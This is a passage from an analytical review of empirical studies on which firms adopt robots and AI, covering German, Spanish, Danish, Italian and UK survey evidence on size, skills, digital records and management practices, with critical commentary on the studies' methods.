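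The other technologies are more doubtful controls. They include sensors and machine vision, which a large plant may buy for the same production line as its robots, so controlling for them may hide part of the effect of size.

### Skilled labour

Plants with more university graduates were less likely to adopt robots. The usual explanation is that graduates do more complex work, which is harder to automate. The n in the decision rule is smaller for a plant with 100 employees, 40 of them design engineers, than for a plant of the same size where nearly everyone works on the line. Consistent with this, Koch and colleagues found that Spanish firms with a larger share of their staff in manufacturing jobs were more likely to adopt robots.

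In Germany, the association appears only in manufacturing. In other sectors the estimate is almost exactly zero, perhaps because a hospital or a shop has few jobs that robots could do, whatever its share of graduates. The share of graduates is also only a rough guide to low-skilled labour, since many skilled German workers trained as apprentices and have no degree.

### Exports

Exporting raised the chance of adopting robots by 3.0 percentage points in Germany, which is more than the average chance of adopting them. Exporters sell to more customers, so they gain more from a lower cost per unit. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both studies compared exporters with other producers of similar size.

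Koch and colleagues suggest that exporters may also learn about foreign technology or face stiffer competition. They could test the first idea with a survey question on whether firms had taken up technologies from abroad. Firms that had were about 5 percentage points more likely to adopt robots, but the difference fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the make-up of the workforce.

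Adopting robots could also lead firms to export. Alguacil, Lo Turco and Martínez-Zarzoso (2022), in *Robot adoption and export performance*, found that Spanish manufacturers became much more likely to export after adopting robots, while Koch and colleagues found no such effect in the same survey. If Alguacil and colleagues are right, a survey taken at a single point in time will exaggerate how well exporting predicts robot adoption. The German and Spanish estimates largely avoid this problem because they use export status from before adoption.

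In the American survey, 29 percent of exporters and 27 percent of other plants had robots. This is weak evidence against the European finding, because only 68 of the 428 plants exported and, in the fullest establishment-level model, the confidence interval for exporters' odds of having robots runs from about half those of other plants to more than double.

### Wages and labour shortages

Average wages did not predict robot adoption in Germany. In Spain, the association was either insignificant or negative, depending on the other traits in the regression. Since robots save labour, firms with expensive labour should want them more, but a high average wage usually means a skilled workforce, whose work is harder to automate.

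A minimum wage is a better test because it raises the cost of low-paid workers without changing their skills. Germany introduced one in 2015. Manufacturing plants that said they had raised wages because of it were 3.0 percentage points more likely to adopt robots, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Deng and colleagues note that Fan, Hu and Tang found a similar effect among Chinese firms. The University of Zurich's *Rising wages and automation* also describes a 2025 patent study by David Hémous and colleagues, which supports the link. It found that higher wages led firms to invent more automation technology, but not more of other kinds, such as energy-saving technology. However, that study covers the firms that develop machines, not the plants that buy them.

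Labour can also be scarce without becoming more expensive. Benmelech and Zator, whose paper incorporates Zator's earlier work, used the IAB panel to study plants that struggled to find workers in 2014. Two years later, these plants rated themselves 0.3 points higher than other plants did on a ten-point scale of how well equipped they were with automation and digital technology relative to their sector. The difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the scale covers cloud computing as well as robots, but these plants also added more robots between 2014 and 2018. Plants that complained of high labour costs did not rate themselves higher. Benmelech and Zator think this may be because collective agreements keep German wages from adjusting, so a shortage leads to unfilled vacancies.

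Deng and colleagues used the same panel and found the opposite. Plants that were short of skilled workers were just under 1 percentage point less likely to adopt their first robot, though the association was clear only outside manufacturing. They suggest that a plant needs skilled staff to use robots. The two results can both be right. A carmaker with 50 robots and a team of programmers might respond to a shortage by buying ten more, while a small plant that can't hire a programmer might put off buying its first. Deng and colleagues excluded plants that already had robots, so they would observe only the small plant's response.

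### What following plants over time adds

Measuring size before adoption rules out the possibility that the robots made the plant large. Growth after adoption explains only a small part of the size difference. Koch and colleagues estimate that Spanish firms employed about 10 percent more people within four years of adopting robots, while German robot users in 2018 were about four times as large as other plants in their industry and state. Unless robots keep adding jobs at that rate for decades, most of the difference must have existed before adoption.

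The order of events matters more for how firms organise work, because Spanish firms reported more changes in their organisational methods after they adopted robots. Reverse causation is therefore a real risk, and it may be one for management practices and culture too.

Foreign ownership did not clearly predict adoption in either the German or the Spanish study. However, *Multinationals, Robots, and the Labor Share* (2024) followed Spanish manufacturers over time and found that they became more likely to use robots after a multinational acquired them. The results may differ partly because the earlier studies excluded firms that already had robots, including the foreign-owned firms that had automated soonest. Leigh and colleagues speculate that a foreign parent may pass on an internal culture of using robots, but it could equally pass on money, engineers and orders.

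Even when size is measured before adoption, something else may cause both. Suppose two plants each have 80 workers in 2012. One wins a large contract, hires 40 people by 2014 and buys two robots in 2016. In the data, this looks like an effect of size, because the plant that was larger in 2014 adopts robots. But paying the other plant to hire 40 people would not have led it to buy robots, because it has no extra orders to fill. For this reason, Koch and colleagues' description of their adoption findings as causal seems too strong. Deng and colleagues call theirs correlational.

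A growing order book could also explain the link between labour shortages and automation, since a busy plant struggles to hire and has money for machines. Benmelech and Zator tried to address this by using the share of other plants in the same district that had trouble hiring. Because a local boom could raise demand as well, they repeated the test on plants that exported at least 20 percent of their output, and the association became stronger. The check is sensible, but their analysis has only about 25 plants per district on average. *Stretched thin* (vom Berge, 2026) shows that the IAB panel is not representative of small regions and that averaging its answers there can produce very large errors.

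### Whether these predictors still hold

The German robot figures end in 2018 and the Spanish ones in 2016. More recent papers based on German plant data are mostly about what happens to workers after plants adopt robots. *Robots, occupations, and worker age* (Deng, Müller and colleagues, 2024) found no fall in employment for any occupation or age group. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (2025) examines whether works councils, which represent employees within a plant, protect existing staff. Neither paper shows whether size and exporting still predict adoption.

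Size may matter less now than it used to. Leigh and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of an industrial robot fell from over $130,000 in 1995 to under $30,000 by the late 2010s, which lowers the fixed cost of adoption. In their survey, recent adopters typically had 48 employees and early adopters 162, although the early adopters had had more time to grow. German plants that used only robots costing more than €50,000 were about 55 percent larger than other robot users, so smaller plants seem to use cheaper models.

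In Spain, the gap in robot use between smaller and larger firms had not closed by 2014, although robots had become cheaper. Between 1990 and 2014, the share of firms using robots rose from under 5 percent to almost 20 percent among firms with up to 200 employees, and from about a third to 60 percent among larger firms.

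## Danish firms and their workforce records: education and digital systems

Denmark's official registers record the education, age, occupation and pay of everyone a firm employs. Pulito and colleagues linked these records to two technology surveys and used data on each firm's workforce in 2022 to predict whether the firm reported using AI in 2023 or 2024.

The order of events is less certain than in the German robot study. Deng and colleagues left out plants that already had robots, but the Danish analysis includes firms that may have used AI for years before 2022. If a bank adopted machine learning in 2018 and then hired mathematicians to run it, it would look in the data as if having mathematicians had led the bank to adopt AI.

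### Who answered the surveys

Statistics Denmark invited about 10,000 private firms with at least five employees to complete a survey in summer 2023, and repeated the survey in autumn 2024. It received 2,326 completed responses in 2023 (a response rate of 23.1 percent) and 1,907 in 2024 (18.9 percent).

Larger firms were much more likely to answer. Respondents had 90 employees on average, compared with 36 across all Danish firms of this kind. Because the registers also cover firms that did not answer, Pulito and colleagues could estimate each firm's chance of responding and weight each respondent by the inverse of that chance. A respondent with a 10 percent chance, for example, counts as ten firms. After weighting, the average size falls to 38 employees.

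The weights can correct only for traits in the registers, which don't record how keen managers are on AI. The opening screen told respondents that the survey was about technology, among other things, so managers who were keen on AI may have been more likely to fill it in, which would make the estimated adoption rates too high.

### Three groups of technology

Pulito and colleagues divide the technologies into three groups. The first, "core AI", covers machine learning (software that learns patterns from data), natural language processing, machine vision and voice recognition. After weighting, 31 percent of firms used at least one of these, ranging from 13 percent in logistics to 65 percent in information and communication. The second group, generative AI, was included only in the 2024 survey, when about 50 percent of firms used it. The third group, other advanced technologies, includes robots,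 automated storage, radio tags, augmented reality and touch-screen kiosks. Between 31 and 41 percent of firms used at least one of these, depending on the region. This group's figures are a poor measure of robot use because a shop with self-checkout counts as an adopter just as a factory with welding robots does.

Another 23 percent of firms did not know whether they used core AI. Pulito and colleagues count them as non-adopters, while Acemoglu and colleagues dropped such answers from the American data. Dropping them would raise the Danish rate from 31 to 40 percent. Pulito and colleagues argue that their choice is conservative because it would weaken the associations they find, which is true if uncertainty is spread evenly across firms. But if firms with few graduates are more often unsure, counting them as non-adopters would make graduates look like a better predictor than they are. Pulito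 and colleagues refer readers to their final section for a test of other ways to classify these answers, but that section does not include one.

In a separate survey of Danish residents, 33 percent said their current or most recent workplace used core AI, which Pulito and colleagues consider close to the 31 percent from the firm survey. But many workers probably don't know that their employer uses AI. Core AI users are larger than other firms, and the paper's averages imply that they employ about half of the workers in the firm survey's population. If everyone knew what their employer used, closer to half of residents should have said yes, although the residents' survey also covers public employees and people out of work. Among managers, 53 percent said yes, compared with 24 percent of production workers.

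### The main estimates

The table compares firms in the same industry and province, holding constant their other recorded traits, such as productivity, exports, ownership and the age of their staff. The numbers are percentage-point differences in the chance of adoption. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Difference between firms | Core AI | Generative AI | Other advanced technologies |
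|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent more employees | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Digital records one standard deviation more extensive | +8.1 | +8.7 | +5.8 |
| Cloud services important to the firm | +6.9 | +12.1 | No clear difference |
| Share of STEM graduates 10 points higher | +1.6 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Share of other graduates 10 points higher | +1.8 | +3.1 | No clear difference |

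The size estimate looks small because it compares firms that differ in size by only 10 percent. A firm with 200 employees would be about 12 percentage points more likely to use core AI than a similar firm with 20.

Firm size also predicts adoption of generative AI, although the technology's fixed cost is close to zero. One reason may be that a larger firm is more likely to have at least one employee who uses ChatGPT. Relative to the average adoption rate, size matters slightly less for generative AI than for core AI.

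Exporting and productivity, by contrast, did not clearly predict any of the three groups in this comparison.

### A chart that contradicts the regression

The paper also contains a bar chart in which the smallest firms use core AI most, with 40 percent of firms with 5 to 9 employees using it and 19 percent of those with 100 or more. Pulito and colleagues suggest that start-ups and small knowledge-intensive firms could account for this. The chart and the regression could in principle both be right, because only the regression compares firms in the same industry. But core AI users are also larger in the paper's simple averages, with a mean of 63 employees compared with 25 for non-users.

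The most likely explanation is a plotting error, because the ten numbers in the size chart are the same as those in an appendix chart of adoption by region. The figures for the region around Copenhagen, 40 percent for core AI and 38 percent for other advanced technologies, also appear for firms with 5 to 9 employees. The size chart almost certainly shows regional figures under the wrong labels. Pulito and colleagues had already presented both charts with identical numbers in conference slides from November 2025, but they concluded there that bigger firms adopt more.

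Swedish figures are also more consistent with the regression than with the chart. According to Statistics Sweden's *Artificiell intelligens i Sverige 2025*, 31 percent of Swedish firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 72 percent of those with 250 or more.

### Digital records and cloud services

Firms rated how much of their information they stored digitally in six areas: human resources, finance, marketing, customer feedback, supply chain and production. Each area scores 0 to 3, so the digitalisation index runs from 0 to 18. In regressions with different controls, firms that scored one standard deviation (nearly 5 points) higher on the index were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to use core AI.

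This fits the decision rule. A hotel chain with ten years of guest complaints in a database can have software sort them next week, while a chain with paper records would have to type them up first, which raises A, the cost of reorganising. The association is strong in manufacturing and knowledge-intensive services, but small and not statistically significant in trade and transport.

Timing is also a bigger problem for the digital measures than for the others. Education, size and the other register traits date from 2022, but the digitalisation index and the cloud question come from the survey itself. An appendix describes the index as referring to 2022, but respondents rated it in 2023 or 2024, on the same form where they reported their AI use. A firm may have digitised its records because it had bought an AI system that needed them. Common-source bias may also inflate the link, since the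 same respondent answered both questions. As Pulito and colleagues point out, cloud services increasingly come with AI features, so the cloud question and the AI question may partly record the same purchase. The 8 to 10 points are therefore good evidence that digital records and AI use are associated, but much weaker evidence that digitising would lead a firm to adopt AI.

### Graduates, with and without STEM degrees

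Pulito and colleagues' main finding is that firms with more STEM graduates are more likely to use core AI, while firms with more graduates from other fields are more likely to use generative AI. The generative AI result is more robust. Firms where the share of non-STEM graduates was 10 percentage points higher were 3.1 points more likely to use generative AI, and the estimate rose to 4.7 points with further controls. Lawyers, economists and marketing staff write a lot, so a text generator can help with much of their work.

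The finding about core AI is fragile. When Pulito and colleagues added the shares of women, immigrants and union members and the average hourly wage, the STEM estimate fell from 1.6 to 1.0 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.6 to 2.6. Workforces with many STEM graduates tend to have fewer women, so it is hard to tell whether the degrees matter or whether both traits reflect the kind of work the firm does. The wage is also a doubtful control, because firms pay STEM graduates more. The estimate for non-STEM graduates stayed at about 1.7 points, so graduates of both kinds seem to predict core AI, with little sign that STEM graduates predict it better.

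Manufacturing may be an exception. Manufacturing firms with a 10 percentage point higher share of STEM graduates were 4.5 percentage points more likely to use core AI, while the share of other graduates had no clear association with its use.

Pulito and colleagues also ran a lasso, a method that starts with a long list of predictors and drops those that add little to predictive accuracy. One version kept STEM graduates as a predictor of core AI. A stricter version, almost as accurate, dropped every measure of education and kept only firm size, digitalisation and cloud services.

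By contrast, firms with more workers who had technical training but no degree, such as electricians and mechanics, were less likely to use core or generative AI, although the strength of the evidence depends on the controls. German manufacturers with a high share of graduates tended to have fewer robots. Both results fit the decision rule, because n counts different people for each technology. Robots take over tasks on the production line, while most of these AI systems work on text and data.

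Workers' occupations give a more direct estimate of n. Researchers have published several indexes of how far AI could do or affect the work in each occupation, and Pulito and colleagues tested five of them, using each firm's mix of occupations in 2015. With the best-performing index, firms one standard deviation more exposed were 8.9 percentage points more likely to use core AI. Three of the study's four authors helped create that index. With an index built from patents, the difference was 0.7 points and not significant. An index of what language models can do also performed poorly, but the outcome excluded generative AI, so this was hardly a fair test.

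### From adopting AI to using more of it

About half of core AI users had only one of the four core technologies. Among all core AI users, larger firms and those with more digital records used more technologies in total, but the share of graduates no longer made a consistent difference. Firms used about 0.15 more technologies for every 10 percent increase in their average hourly wage. Foreign-owned firms used roughly 0.6 more technologies than Danish-owned ones in most versions of the model, although foreign ownership had not predicted whether firms adopted core AI. The number of technologies doesn't measure how heavily firms use each one.

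Firms also reported their concerns about adopting AI. Legal issues were the most common (45 percent), followed by insufficient infrastructure (40 percent) and cost (29 percent). Pulito and colleagues conclude that organisational and regulatory bottlenecks limit AI adoption, rather than general resistance to the technology. However, the answer options did not include resistance from staff or managers, so the responses can't support the claim about resistance. The American survey also left out this option.

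### What a pseudo R-squared of 0.17 means

Pulito and colleagues use a logit model, which keeps predicted chances between 0 and 100 percent. It has no ordinary R-squared, so researchers usually report a substitute:

pseudo R² = 1 − (L₁ / L₀)

Here L₁ is the log-likelihood of the full model, which is higher when the model gives higher probabilities to what firms actually did. L₀ is the log-likelihood of a model that uses only the average adoption rate. Firm traits alone gave a value of 0.11. Adding the education, age and occupations of the workforce raised it to 0.15, and adding industry and province raised it to 0.167.

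As with the American data, what the model leaves unexplained is not evidence that culture matters. A pseudo R-squared of 0.17 also does not mean that 83 percent is unexplained, because the measure is not a share of anything and can stay well below 1 even when a model gets every firm's chance of adopting right. Suppose that half of all firms have a 10 percent chance of adopting AI and the other half a 52 percent chance, for an average of 31 percent, and that the rest is luck. A researcher who knew which half each firm was in could not predict adoption any better, but would still get a pseudo R-squared of only 0.18.

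So a value of 0.17 is compatible with culture playing a large role or none. The 0.17 may include some of culture's influence, if innovative firms digitise their records sooner and hire more graduates. Finding out would require measuring culture and adding it to the model, which the Danish surveys don't allow. Because the Danish value isn't an ordinary R-squared, it also can't be compared with the R-squared of 0.016 for AI in the American data to argue that Danish firms are more predictable.

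### Earlier investments in Italy

An Italian study provides better evidence on the timing of digital investments. In *Technological path-dependency in AI adoption*, Brunetti, Dughera and Ricci (2025) followed about 7,000 firms with at least nine employees through two surveys by INAPP, a public research institute in Rome. They tested whether firms that had invested in robots or in information technologies (big data, augmented reality or connected devices) between 2015 and 2017 were more likely to invest in AI between 2019 and 2021.

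They were. Earlier investment in either robots or information technologies went with a 1.8-point higher chance of investing in AI, holding constant size, region, industry and the make-up of the workforce and management. That is a big difference, because only 1.3 percent of firms invested in AI at all. (Official statistics put AI use at about 6.4 percent, but a firm can use AI that comes with its existing software without investing in it.)

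Brunetti and colleagues then matched each earlier investor with similar firms that had not invested, and the differences roughly doubled, to 3.6 points for information technologies and 3.4 for robots. They interpret this as a stronger link between comparable firms. Part of the increase may reflect size, since the earlier investors were typically about twice as large as other firms, and large firms invest in AI more often.

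They also argue that firms with robots use AI to replace workers, while firms with big data use it to help workers. Their evidence is that only information technologies clearly predicted training in AI. But the estimates are close, at 0.6 points for information technologies and 0.4 for robots, each with a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4. Although only the first is statistically significant, these results don't show that the two effects differ.

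Earlier investment could predict AI adoption because it leaves a firm with useful data and experience, or because the same kind of firm buys both. Brunetti and colleagues acknowledge this problem and name firm culture and routines among the unmeasured traits that might be responsible. Managers who like to try new things may have bought sensors in 2016 and AI in 2020, even if the sensors did nothing to make the AI cheaper or more useful. Matching can't rule this out, because it pairs firms only on traits the survey recorded.

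## The UK Management and Expectations Survey: management practices predict AI but not robots

Brunetti and colleagues suspected that unmeasured routines might explain why some Italian firms buy one new technology after another. A British government survey measures some of these routines, such as how often managers review performance figures and what staff must do to earn a bonus. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, used management practices in 2020 to predict which firms would be using AI in 2023. Firms with more structured management were more likely to use AI, but no more likely to use robots.

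### Why technology might need matching organisation

The idea behind this comparison is older than the AI boom. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1999), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, argued that information technology and certain ways of organising work are complements, meaning that each is worth more to a firm that also has the other. If V is a firm's yearly profit before it pays for the technology, complementarity means that

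V(both) − V(organisation only) > V(technology only) − V(neither)

The left side is what the technology adds in a firm organised to use it, and the right side is what it adds in any other firm.

Suppose two chains of garden centres can each buy software that forecasts demand at every shop, for £40,000 a year (all numbers are invented). In the first chain, shop managers order their own stock and can act on the forecasts, which are worth £90,000 to the chain. In the second, head office sends every shop the same plants each season, so the forecasts are worth only £10,000. Only the first chain should buy the software. In the decision rule, having an organisation that suits the technology raises s, the saving per worker, or lowers A, the cost of reorganising.

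Bresnahan and colleagues found that information technology complemented broader responsibilities for line workers, more decentralised decisions and more self-managing teams. Skilled workers complemented both the technology and this way of organising. But finding the technology and the organisation together doesn't show which came first, because each makes the other more valuable. For example, a chain that already has forecasting software gains more from letting shop managers order their own stock. The finding also doesn't show whether robots and AI need the same kind of organisation, which Coyle and colleagues investigated.

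### How the management score works

The data come from the Management and Expectations Survey, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs every three years. It covers private firms outside agriculture and finance that have at least ten employees. The survey is voluntary, and about 27 percent of some 53,000 firms replied in 2023.

ONS scores each firm from 0 to 1 on each of 16 questions and averages the scores. The questions cover four topics, including key performance indicators (KPIs), which are figures managers track regularly, such as the share of orders that arrive late.

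| Component | Answers that score highest |
|---|---|
| Continuous improvement | The firm tries to anticipate problems as well as fix them |
| KPIs | The firm monitors ten or more, and staff review them at least hourly |
| Targets | Everyone knows the targets, which are quite difficult, and bonuses depend on them |
| Employment practices | The firm promotes on performance, trains its managers for more than ten days a year and acts on underperformance within six months |

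A high score means that management is structured, but not necessarily good. A firm that checks its KPIs hourly scores higher than one that checks them weekly, though an architect's practice would gain little from hourly checks. A firm that reports no underperformance among its managers scores 0 on that question, the same as a firm that knows of underperformance and ignores it.

The score also measures practices, not culture. Two firms that review late deliveries every Monday get the same marks, even if managers in one look for the cause while those in the other look for someone to blame.

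ONS has corrected the scores twice. In the 2020 data, it had coded the questions about bonuses in reverse. It had also treated follow-up answers as missing, instead of as zeros, for firms with no KPIs or targets. Coyle and colleagues have left two items out of the 2020 score while they investigate the data further, and have repeated their regressions with the official scores as a check.

### The main estimate

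For each technology, firms could answer that they used it, had only tested it, had neither tested nor used it, did not know, or considered it not applicable to their business. Coyle and colleagues compare firms that used AI with firms that thought it applicable but had neither tested nor used it. They exclude the "not applicable" firms, half of those that answered, because such a firm may have no use for AI, however well its managers run it. They also exclude firms that had only tested AI or did not know.

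This leaves 1,292 firms with the necessary data from both years. About a third of them used AI, a high share because the analysis drops so many non-users. ONS estimates that 9 percent of all firms in the survey's population used AI in 2023.

Coyle and colleagues hold constant each firm's size, age, industry, region and productivity. The coefficient on the management score is then about 0.26, so a firm with a score of 1 would be about 26 percentage points more likely to use AI than a firm with a score of 0. Few firms differ by that much. The standard deviation of the score is 0.163, so a firm that scores one standard deviation higher is roughly 4 percentage points (0.26 × 0.163) more likely to use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 7 points.

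Management practices predict AI use, but only weakly. In 2020, AI users had an average management score of 0.61, compared with 0.59 for non-users. The score and all the control variables together explain only about 2 percent of the variation in AI use. In Denmark, the association between digital records and core AI was about twice as strong, although managers reported both on the same form.

The British study is less exposed to common-source bias, because firms described their management three years before they reported their AI use. Some firms may already have been using AI when they described their management, since they were not asked about it until 2023. But many of the AI-using firms had probably started recently, because the survey's definition of AI includes chatbots and ChatGPT only appeared in late 2022.

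Better-managed firms are more likely to answer the survey twice, which could distort the results. As a check, Coyle and colleagues used only the 2023 survey, which gave them a larger sample. The appendix table that should show the result for AI use repeats the figures for firms' plans to adopt AI, but another appendix table gives the result for AI use as a coefficient of 0.28 for 3,698 firms. The main estimate therefore doesn't seem to depend on which firms answered twice.

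### Which management practices predict AI

Coyle and colleagues also ran a separate regression for each component of the 2020 score.

| Component | Coefficient | Difference in AI use per standard deviation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous improvement | 0.10 | +1.8 points | No |
| KPIs | 0.22 | +4.4 points | Only at the looser 10 percent level |
| Targets | 0.17 | +3.5 points | Yes |
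| Employment practices | 0.08 | +1.9 points | No |

*Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses* (Poquiz and Nguyen, 2026), a summary of their joint paper with Coyle and Riley, gives three possible reasons why KPIs and targets matter most. A firm that tracks KPIs already collects data that an AI system can use. It may also want AI in order to track its operations better. Finally, AI often affects several departments at once, so it helps if each has explicit targets that settle who does what and by when.

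If KPIs predicted AI only for the first reason, they should stop predicting it once firms with similar data habits are compared. Coyle and colleagues controlled for the number of types of data analysis that a firm used, from summary statistics to algorithmic models. The coefficient for KPIs fell from 0.22 to 0.14 and was no longer significant, while the coefficient for targets fell only slightly, to 0.14, and remained significant. Only the result for targets still holds, although they conclude that their results do in general. The control is also doubtful, because firms reported their data analysis in 2023, and a firm that used AI would be likely to tick "algorithmic models".

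The ranking of the four components is much less certain than the overall link. The estimates for KPIs and employment practices are too imprecise to show that one matters more than the other. Continuous improvement rests on a single question in ONS's published scoring scheme. The average score is 0.87, so most firms must have chosen one of the top two answers, and the question can't separate adopters from non-adopters well. When Coyle and colleagues used the 2023 scores, continuous improvement had the largest coefficient, at 0.25. They suggest that using AI may have improved firms' practices by then, but the larger sample may also have picked up a link that was already there.

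### Whether the link is specific to AI

Coyle and colleagues claim that management practices predict the use of AI in a way that they do not predict the use of other technologies. They repeated the regression for robots, cloud computing, specialised software (such as accounting packages) and specialised equipment (such as computer-controlled machine tools). The table converts their coefficients into percentage points per standard deviation, assuming that scores vary by the same amount in each group of firms.

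| Technology | Firms answering "not applicable" | Share of users after dropping them | Difference in use: main comparison | Difference in use: "not applicable" firms kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 32% | +4.3 points | +3.4 points |
| Robots | 65% | 40% | −0.3 (not significant) | +1.1 (10 percent level only) |
| Cloud computing | 8% | 93% | +1.9 points | +4.9 points |
| Specialised software | 14% | 93% | +0.1 (not significant) | +4.9 points |
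| Specialised equipment | 32% | 89% | +0.4 (not significant) | +2.7 points |

In the main comparison, the coefficient for robots is −0.018, based on 973 firms, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.11. A firm one standard deviation higher on the management score could therefore be up to 2 percentage points more or less likely to use robots, but a link as strong as the main estimate for AI is unlikely.

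Coyle and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the coefficients for AI and robots are equal, but they report no test of it. Only the AI coefficient is significant, which doesn't show that the two differ. The published figures allow a rough test. The coefficients differ by 0.28, which is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference (about 0.11) if the two estimates are independent, so the difference is probably real. The estimates are not fully independent, because some firms appear in both regressions. The same calculation for AI and cloud computing gives a difference of 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

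The comparisons with cloud computing, software and equipment have a more basic problem, which is that about nine in ten firms already use these technologies once the "not applicable" firms are excluded, so better management can hardly raise the share further. Coyle and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling for cloud computing. If the link is measured in odds (users divided by non-users) instead, it is stronger for the cloud than for AI. A management score one standard deviation higher goes with odds of using the cloud that are more than a third higher, and odds of using AI that are about a fifth higher. Robots are the only fair comparison with AI in the table, because plenty of firms that could use them do not.

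If the "not applicable" firms are instead kept and counted as non-users, management predicts the use of AI, cloud computing, software and equipment, and has a weak positive link with robots. ONS found a similar result with its 2023 scores in *Management Practices and the Adoption of Technology and Artificial Intelligence in UK Firms* (2025). Holding size, age, industry and region constant, ONS estimates that 2 percent of firms at the 10th percentile of the management score use AI, compared with 10 percent at the 90th. For robots the figures are 1 and 3 percent, and for cloud computing 58 and 77 percent.

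Which comparison is better depends on what firms mean by "not applicable". As in the American survey, most firms that say this about robots are probably right, but firms that say it about AI may just not have thought of a use. In the 2023 survey, ONS found that the most common barrier to AI was difficulty identifying a use for it, which 39 percent of firms reported, compared with 21 percent for cost. If well-managed firms are better at finding uses, dropping the "not applicable" firms leaves out part of management's effect on AI adoption. Dropping them therefore seems more reasonable for robots than for AI.

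The evidence supports a narrower claim than Coyle and colleagues make. Management practices predict AI adoption better than robot adoption, whichever firms are included, but AI adoption is not the only thing they predict.

### Whether AI was simply newer

Coyle and colleagues think AI needs structured management because it still requires attention after a firm buys it. Its accuracy can fall as conditions change, and someone must interpret its output and decide whether to act on it. A head office, by contrast, can approve a robot based on a financial calculation.

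Their alternative explanation is that AI was new in 2023 and the other technologies were not. When a technology is new, firms can't copy other firms or buy a well-tested package, so those with structured management may cope better. Later, suppliers simplify the product and management matters less. If so, the same survey in the early years of cloud computing might have shown a strong link between management and cloud adoption.

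This explanation works well for cloud computing and software, which most firms already had. It works less well for robots, which factories have used for decades but only 4 percent of British firms used in 2023. Coyle and colleagues suggest that robot use in Britain may depend more on production volume, competition or the lack of a national industrial strategy than on how managers run each firm. The German and American evidence on plant size and production volume makes the first plausible. One survey of AI use can't show whether management predicts AI use because AI is new or because using it has a lasting need for structured management. If management predicts AI use less well in later surveys, once most firms have used it for years, newness will look like the better explanation.

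### Firms that carried out their plans

ONS also has evidence on what firms did after 2023. It linked the management survey to a separate business survey from 2024 and looked at firms that had planned to adopt AI that year. Among planners in the top tenth of management scores, 48 percent went on to use AI, compared with 31 percent of those with middling scores and 17 percent of those in the second-lowest tenth. (ONS withheld the figure for the lowest tenth to protect confidentiality.)

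Structured management may help firms carry out their plans, perhaps because someone is responsible for the target and reviews it every month. In the decision rule, such firms would have a lower A. But 27 percent of firms that had not planned to adopt AI also reported using it in 2024, not far below the 38 percent among all firms that had planned to. ONS does not split the firms without plans by management score. If well-managed firms adopted AI more often with or without a plan, the gap between 48 and 17 percent would reflect how much they wanted AI, or how large they were, rather than how well they carried out plans. The figures are also unweighted and not adjusted for other differences between firms.

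A pilot survey suggests that the link between management practices and AI adoption may extend to the public sector. Daniel, Dey-Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Public Sector Management Practices Survey Pilot, 2023*, scored public bodies' management practices in a similar way. Bodies in the top tenth were 1.7 times as likely as those in the bottom tenth to have adopted AI or to plan to. The result is preliminary, since only 13 percent of the bodies replied and most respondents were in education.

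The pilot also listed employee resistance as a possible barrier, which the American and Danish surveys did not, although it asked about improving management rather than adopting AI. Among the best-managed bodies, 28 percent named employee resistance as a barrier, compared with 5 percent of the worst-managed. This is probably because people resist changes only when managers try to make them, not because well-managed organisations have more stubborn staff. Low reported resistance in a survey may therefore mean that the firms change very little.

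### Management and AI across countries

In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared each country's share of firms using AI in 2025 with its management score from an international survey of manufacturers in 2013 and 2014. Across eight European countries, the correlation was 0.81. Eight countries is a very small sample, though, and richer countries may have both better-managed factories and more AI.

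Their survey of workers is more informative. It covered about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in early 2026: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. Workers said whether their employer linked rewards to individual performance, promoted people on performance rather than length of service, and acted when someone consistently performed poorly. Those who scored their employer one standard deviation higher on these three questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use generative AI at work. The link held when comparing workers with similar personal traits in similar firms.

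To find out what such employers do differently, Bick and colleagues compared workers by whether their employer encouraged AI use, provided AI tools or offered AI training. With encouragement alone, 47 percent of workers used AI, compared with 21 percent with tools alone and 10 percent with none of the three. Once Bick and colleagues held all three constant, the management index no longer predicted AI use.

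Management may still matter. Well-managed firms may get more of their workers to use AI by encouraging it and paying for the tools, in which case controlling for them hides the effect of management. The result is evidence against the idea that performance pay alone leads workers to find AI tools for themselves. However, all the measures come from workers' own reports, and people who use AI every day may be more likely to remember being encouraged.

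The practices that predict AI use in the British firm data differ from those that predict it in the workers' answers. Two of the three questions that Bick and colleagues asked, on promotion and poor performance, belong to the employment practices component of the British score, which did not clearly predict AI use. The third, on rewards, is closest to the questions about bonuses in the targets component. The two studies also measure different outcomes, AI use by firms and AI use by workers, and different practices may encourage each.

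Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the paper by Bick and colleagues, attributes most of the gap in AI use between America and Europe to management practices. Bick and colleagues are more cautious. They find that employer encouragement alone statistically accounts for about 80 percent of the average gap, but they call their evidence correlational and say that encouragement and performance-focused management may both reflect a deeper trait of the organisation. Culture is an obvious candidate, but they did not measure it.

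### Central targets and local decisions

The British survey also asks firms with several sites where they make certain decisions. Coyle and colleagues call product development centralised if only headquarters can decide to introduce a new product or service. Among 574 firms with several sites, those with centralised product development were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that left such decisions to their sites, holding the management score constant. The confidence interval for this difference runs from about 1 to 10 points.

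Centralised recruitment was associated with a similar gap of 5.2 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to be significant. Whether sites needed permission to spend more than £1,000 on equipment made little difference. The survey offers only modest support for the view that decentralised firms adopt more AI, because just one of the three results was clear.

Coyle and colleagues suggest that people at the sites know best where AI would be useful. They also warn that local product development may be a proxy for something else, such as sites that do very different work, a franchise system, or an innovative culture. Unlike the management score, local product development had a similar association with robots. Firms that centralised product development were 7.9 percentage points less likely to use robots, though this result is significant only at the 10 percent level and comes from 382 firms.

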